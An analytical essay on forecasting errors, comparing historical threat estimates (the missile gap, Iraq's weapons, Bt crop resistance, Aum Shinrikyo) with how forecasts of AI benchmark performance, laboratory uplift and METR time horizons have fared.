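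A disaster can also lead a government to overestimate threats. The mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons came a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when an analyst would have faced far worse consequences for missing another threat than for exaggerating one. Davis attributes the estimate to other pressures, and nobody can separate the effects of all these pressures in a single case. But a willingness to warn on weaker evidence would have pushed the analysts in the same direction.

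## When experts expected too much of an adversary

American intelligence agencies had expected far too much of an adversary before the Iraq estimate. In the late 1950s they expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but it deployed only a handful. Scientists have also expected insects to evolve resistance sooner than they did, and terrorism experts have predicted mass killings that never happened. If experts generally underestimate adversaries, such cases should be rare, but a list of examples can't show how rare they are.

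### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the intelligence agencies' joint estimates in a paper included in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970).

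| Date of estimate | Period it concerned | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers probable |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Stoertz thought even the last figure was somewhat high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, while the CIA had expected 36. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who put the 1961 totals at four Soviet ICBMs and about 40 American ones. If he was right, the February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

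The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself because they monitored nearly all successful Soviet test flights, but they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal" and that the board would have preferred to give no numbers. The board included them because the missile was such a serious threat.

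The analysts filled the gap by asking what a capable opponent would do. American bombers and missiles stood on unprotected bases, and mid-1961 looked like the best time for the Soviets to threaten them, so the analysts expected a large, steady build-up. A defender–attacker–defender model relies on much the same assumption that the opponent will take the most damaging option available. But the agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, and to develop a smaller replacement. The Soviets were still adapting, but this decision left them weak for several years.

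The analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not rule it out. This was reasonable while they could observe little of the country. But by September 1961, when the US intelligence community issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. They had found three launch complexes, all still under construction, and two more possible ones.

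The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, partly because Moscow's aggressive foreign policy seemed to indicate a large force. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged this reasoning by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The Air Force also stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, though that doesn't prove it exaggerated on purpose.

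Politicians then compared figures that measured different things. Until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, and critics compared this with the number the United States *planned* to deploy. It is also nearly impossible to prove that a forecast of what an adversary could do was too high, because an adversary that built a small force might have been able to build a larger one.

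Experts had earlier overestimated the threat of a German atomic bomb. Fear of one motivated many of the scientists who urged the United States to build its own, but in June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort because a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the resources. The Bulletin still considers the American scientists right to have gone ahead, given how little they knew. A few years later, many veterans of the same American project were at the CIA, where they underestimated the Soviet Union.

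### Iraq's missing weapons

*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) set out what US intelligence agencies believed that October. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, whose *Case Study* compared the agencies' beliefs with the group's findings.

| Estimate of October 2002 | What the Survey Group found |
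|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2010 | No attempt to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had 100 to 500 tons | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of new production |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them | No stocks and no mobile factories |
| Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the UN allowed | Correct |

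An earlier underestimate helped produce this overestimate. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had hidden a programme far more advanced than they had believed. Analysts then assumed that Iraq was probably hiding weapons again. The WMD Commission considers this a reasonable hypothesis, but says it hardened into a presumption, until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons.

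Analysts came to treat contrary evidence as a sign of deception. Iraq was buying strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but analysts called this a cover story.

The analysts should have become less confident when searches found nothing. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and a search would miss them 70% of the time. One failed search should lower their confidence only to 74%, but five independent ones should lower it to 40%. If the country is very good at hiding things, the searches tend to fail together, so five failures should lower confidence by less, but a failed search should never raise it.

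The agencies also relied on one informant, code-named Curveball, for nearly all their information about the mobile factories, and he had made it up. CIA analysts trusted him partly because his stories fitted what they already believed.

The Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts uniformly told it that pressure had not changed their judgements. Such denials are weak evidence if, as Davis believes, pressure often works without analysts noticing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October 2002 one "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers. The suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons dates from the early 1990s, so pressure in 2002 can't be the whole explanation. But as late as 1997 the agencies acknowledged that they had no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear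 programme, and pressure may have helped turn suspicion into a conclusion.

### Insects and Bt crops

In 1996 farmers began planting cotton and corn engineered to make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik recalled ten years later that many experts had expected pests to become resistant within three years, according to BioEd Online's *Bollworm pest remains beaten*. Some of these predictions were worst-case scenarios.

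Entomologists have since kept an unusually complete record of resistance, counting each combination of one pest species, one country and one Bt protein as a case. A case is called "practical resistance" when more than half of the insects in some population are resistant and the crop controls the pest less well in the field. There were three such cases by 2005 and 26 by 2020, and Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026) count at least 35 in *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) also reports that, of 73 cases examined by 2020, 30 showed no loss of susceptibility and 17 showed only early signs of resistance.

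Counting only the pests that adapted would overstate how fast pests adapt. Tabashnik and Carrière (2017), in *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops and prospects for sustainability*, found that the first 16 cases of practical resistance took 5.2 years on average. Another 17 cases showed no decrease in susceptibility after an average of 10.6 years. Together the 33 cases amount to about 263 years of exposure, or one case of resistance for every 16 years. At a constant rate, a given pest would have about a 17% chance of becoming resistant within three years. The rate was not constant, but most pests clearly needed more than three years. The fall armyworm in Brazil was an exception, overcoming two Bt proteins within two years of the first commercial planting of each.

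Adaptation was slow partly because farmers planted *refuges*, areas of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive. Resistance to Bt is often recessive, so an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on the crop. Such insects are extremely rare at first. If they mated only with each other, all their offspring would be resistant, but a refuge supplies plenty of susceptible mates, so nearly all the offspring inherit just one copy and die when they feed on the Bt crop.

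Let *q* be the share of gene copies that confer resistance, and *f* the share of insects that grow up in the refuge. If insects mate at random and one copy gives no protection, the share in the next generation is

$$q'=\frac{fq+(1-f)q^2}{f+(1-f)q^2}$$

When *q* is one in 1,000 and the refuge is 20%, *q* rises by only 0.4% in the first generation. The table shows how long it takes until more than half the insects are resistant. The last two rows use a version of the formula in which an insect needs only one copy to survive.

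| Insects raised in the refuge | Copies needed to survive on the crop | Generations until most insects are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two | About 260 |
| 5% | Two | About 60 |
| 20% | One | 5 |
| 50% | One | 10 |

At four generations a year, the first row comes to 65 years and the third to little more than one. Real insects don't mate at random across a region, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between them. Refuges work far better if the crop is toxic enough to kill insects that carry only one copy of the resistance gene. Tabashnik and Carrière checked this against field data. Crops met that standard in nine of the 13 assessable cases where pests remained susceptible, and in none of the 17 cases with practical resistance or early signs of it.

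The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, allows a comparison between countries. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) reports that farmers in the south-western United States planted refuges from 1996 to 2005, then eradicated the pest with Bt cotton, sterile moth releases and other methods. Chinese farmers unknowingly reversed low levels of resistance by planting cheap second-generation seed, a quarter of which grew into ordinary cotton. In India, many farmers ignored a rule requiring refuges on at least 20% of cotton land. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* dates legal planting of Bt cotton there to 2002 and the first resistant strain to 2008. The countries differ in other ways, but the comparison supports the theory and suggests that three years was too pessimistic for this pest, even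 where refuges were scarce.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed germ weapons

In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Several senior public figures and political scientists then predicted, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, but no such attack occurred in that period.

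The cult had also tried to make biological weapons, and its failures were a reason to doubt the predictions. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons and built its own production plants. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how in 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near targets including two US naval bases and the Japanese parliament. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but it was a vaccine strain. Neither campaign appears to have made anyone ill.

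Bleek attributes much of this to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. The head of the programme had studied viruses at doctoral level but had little experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This difference would explain why the same group succeeded with sarin.

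Fear of the police also held the cult back. It avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because investigators could have traced them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum was a strange organisation that often bungled its work, so its failure doesn't show that a more careful group would fail. Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to spread germs through the air or to use anthrax, the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI attributed them to an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who had the skill that Aum lacked. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory,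 compared with 1% of those with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

### Which mistakes people remember

There are many examples of both underestimated and overestimated adversaries, but counting them would not show which error is more common, because people notice the two at different rates. Suppose forecasters make 100 serious underestimates and 100 serious overestimates. Many of the underestimates end in an attack or an epidemic, and historians write about 50 of them. Most of the overestimates end with nothing happening, and historians write about five. Underestimates will then make up 91% of the cases historians write about, even though forecasters made both errors equally often. The missile gap and the Iraq estimate are well-known overestimates because one influenced an election and the other a war.

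Some apparent overestimates are successful warnings. If entomologists predict resistance within three years and farmers respond by planting refuges, the refuges may delay resistance beyond that point. To score the prediction fairly, we need to know what the entomologists expected with and without refuges.

Hindsight distorts the cases that do become famous. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more predictable than people who did not know did. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of inquiries like its own. A historian who starts from a surprise attack can pick out the signs that pointed to it, but the analysts at the time also had to deal with all the irrelevant ones.

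Suppose a certain sign appears before 90% of attacks, but also in 10% of weeks when no attack is coming, and there is one attack every 500 weeks. To the historian the sign looks like an excellent warning. For an analyst who sees it, the chance of an attack is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.002}{0.9\times0.002+0.1\times0.998}\approx1.8\%$$

That may still justify a cheap precaution, but ignoring the sign was not as foolish as it later appears.

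Dissenters also look wiser or more foolish once the outcome is known. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau rightly doubted that the aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme. In 1961 the dissenting head of Air Force intelligence was further from the truth than the majority. An inquiry into a single failure will usually find someone who was right, but it can't show whether officials should listen to that person next time.

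### A study that could settle the question

To measure how often experts make each error, researchers should choose a field and collect every dated forecast in it before anyone knows the outcomes. They should write the scoring rules in advance and have people who haven't seen the forecasts decide what happened. They should score forecasts of what an adversary *will* do separately from those of what it *could* do, and record any countermeasures that followed. They should also keep open forecasts in the count.

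Such a study would have to be large. If the true share of outcomes above the median forecast is 60%, rather than the 50% expected without bias, a study needs about 190 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. If each weapons programme has ten forecasts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs about 1,070 forecasts covering 107 programmes.

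Each existing dataset has an important gap. Wohlstetter counted errors in both directions, but the 51 predictions he used were all about one country's build-up, and he chose them knowing the results. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, underconfident. This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence forecasts are generally poor, but Mandel and Barnes did not design the study to show whether adversaries did more or less than analysts expected.

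For bioterrorism, researchers have collected several past surveys of experts, but there have been too few attacks to test them. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the attack happens. Righetti estimates that, without help from future AI systems, the chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. If that is correct, there is a 96% chance of no such epidemic in 25 years, so 25 years without one would hardly help distinguish this estimate from one ten times lower.

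The record on Bt crops comes closest to covering all the outcomes, because entomologists monitor pests that stay susceptible as well as those that adapt. But it lacks a dated forecast for each pest, made before the crop went on sale. Entomologists could start collecting such forecasts now for the pests that are still susceptible and for each new protein. The first results would come fairly soon, because the insects go through several generations a year.

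## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Forecasters have already begun a small collection like this for AI, with predictions made in advance and outcomes that anyone can look up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most resolved forecasts concern *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Fewer concern *uplift*, how much more a person can do with access to an AI system. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but they overestimated uplift in a careful trial.

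### Exam questions

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by June of each of the next four years. Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in* describes the two most notable benchmarks: MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to postgraduate level.

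The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Even this forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had thought the problems would stay hard for longer. In June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, so AI systems had made nearly four years of expected progress in one year. On MMLU, the forecast for 2022 was 57% and the result was 68%. The results on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, were less surprising.

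Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, concluded that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. One forecaster explained in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that the contest's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. This forecaster estimated a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but thought the MATH result would almost certainly still have been above it.

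Another early set of forecasts shows less of a pattern. In 2019 the forecasting site Metaculus began offering prize money for predictions of AI progress, most of which were settled before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, the forecasts narrowly beat chance, and the biggest misses had no clear common cause. Some questions were about measures such as the number of new papers in a subfield, which may depend more on conference dates than on what AI can do.

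### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and in each case the forecasters had given the actual outcome a low probability:

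| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The four outcomes were linked, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. Had they been independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest figure in each column, which for the superforecasters was 2.3%.

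The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So these forecasters were not simply doubtful about new technology. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

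Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules. One was a static forecast, which assumes that nothing will change, and the other extended the current trend. The static forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. It did well overall partly because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that the median beat the static forecast, but none that it beat the trend.

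One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose views about the distant future deserve the most trust. So far it has not helped much, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Many of the AI forecasts also cannot be scored yet. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

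Nobody can score forecasts for the middle of the century yet, but we can see how people revise them. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. If forecasters used their evidence well, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates would suggest that they were adjusting too slowly. But one surprising year could also move all these forecasts together, because they respond to the same news.

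### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent said after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

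That summer, a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI could help novices do the work itself. It gave 153 people laboratory materials, little instruction and eight weeks to work. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several leading AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

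| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The percentages correspond to five people out of 76 without AI and four out of 77 with it. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit. The usual 95% range for the AI group's true success rate is about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% for that group was clearly too high, as was the superforecasters' 16%. The forecast of 12% for the internet group could have missed by chance.

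Within a few months of each other, one group of experts greatly underestimated how well AI would do on a test about laboratory work, and another badly overestimated how well it would do in a laboratory. The two groups also differed on what the test result implies about the risk of an epidemic. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done that by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster still put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions, so these answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people find a test result more alarming before it happens than afterward.

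After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of the same size, 7% is about five people, one more than succeeded in 2025. The forecasters may have overcorrected, and Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts will turn out too low, as many forecasts about benchmarks have.

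Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit of the kind behind the worst computer worms. Each hacker would work alone and full-time for three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029. The survey rounds ran between July 2025 and January 2026, with only 17 to 21 people in each. At that time, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working attacks.

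Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, meaning probably too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, was dramatically better at developing exploits. They don't think Mythos has met the threshold, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. They also had not studied Mythos's abilities in depth. They worry that an equally capable model that anyone could freely download and modify might meet the threshold. The forecast is still open, and a high score on a hacking benchmark would not settle it because it concerns what hackers can achieve with AI.

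### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts use a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then see which ones an AI model can do. They fit a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. With these figures, *k* is about 0.8, and GPT-5 has a predicted 26% chance of succeeding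 at a task that takes a person eight hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The human times are for someone new to a project, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a professional who knows the code may be much quicker. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

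From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, but the pace depends on which years and tasks one includes. In January 2026 METR replaced some of its tasks and added others, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
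|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Two people extending the same chart by one year could therefore differ by a factor of nearly five.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Long horizons are also hard to measure, because few of the test tasks are still too difficult for the best models. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the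 estimate's range of uncertainty ran from 5 hours to 66. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

Even forecasters who follow this measure closely have underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third of 421 entrants in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case progress was speeding up. Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure a horizon of that length.

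An expert panel made a similar forecast that spring. Between 20 April and 11 May, its members predicted the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

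The panel's median expert also predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, and its median superforecaster predicted 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May figure. The horizon would reach it in early November 2026 at the pace since 2023, or at the end of January 2027 at the slower pace since 2019. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

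METR published new measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. They used much longer tasks than before and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse when success was hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

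### Hard programming and harder mathematics

In late 2025, the same panel underestimated AI on a difficult programming benchmark, the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. Its median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

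A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The section had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant five of them. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 may have been lucky, but a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right only about one time in 20. The panel had expected that score to take five years.

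*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. This is the panel's longest-range forecast to resolve so far.

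It happened within a year of the paper's release in November 2025. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported in September 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day.

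A 60% forecast is reasonable for something that happens, but this happened surprisingly early. If the experts had thought the event equally likely in every year up to 2040, their forecast would imply about a 6% chance in the first year. Most of them probably expected the chance to start lower and grow, which would make the early result even more surprising. Specialists did no better. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him calling the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

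### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One of its early, checkable milestones was a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score that August was about 75%. The best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

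Another commenter read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The longest that METR had measured by April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the May figure for Claude Mythos was below four. *AI 2027* was therefore at least four months too early on this milestone and at least five on the other. These errors are significant in a scenario that covers only a few years, but they are much smaller than those of the experts who predicted that the virology milestone would come after 2030.

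Forecasters who shared much of the scenario's outlook did well on benchmarks. At the start of 2025, a survey collected predictions for the end of the year from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
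| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some people who guessed too low on Cybench reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters reasonably expected companies to work especially hard on a benchmark they liked to advertise, and so guessed too high.

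Entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because high scores may not mean very much.

### Why high scores may change little

Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, whereas the virology test compared AI with virologists. It showed that o3 could give expert answers to written questions, but the novices in Active Site's trial also had to know what to ask and then do the physical work themselves. Suppose that half of all novices can work out a correct plan using the internet, and that 13% of those can carry it out. About 6.5% would then succeed. If AI raised the share with a correct plan to 95%, about 12% would succeed, and even if every novice had a correct plan, only 13% would. Difficulty carrying out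 plans also seems to have limited Aum Shinrikyo's germ-weapons programme.

The 421 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. This appears to conflict with the trial's result, but both could be right. The rating is a company's judgement about its model, whereas the trial measured how many people succeeded. The trial also used models from the summer, while Epoch AI bases its conclusion on the later GPT-5.2.

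Software benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly make them easier for AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, the model doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Witkin concludes that METR's time-horizon chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

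OpenAI's internal figures show that this is overstated. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's type of curve to the first two, taking three and six hours as rough midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
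| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 55 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

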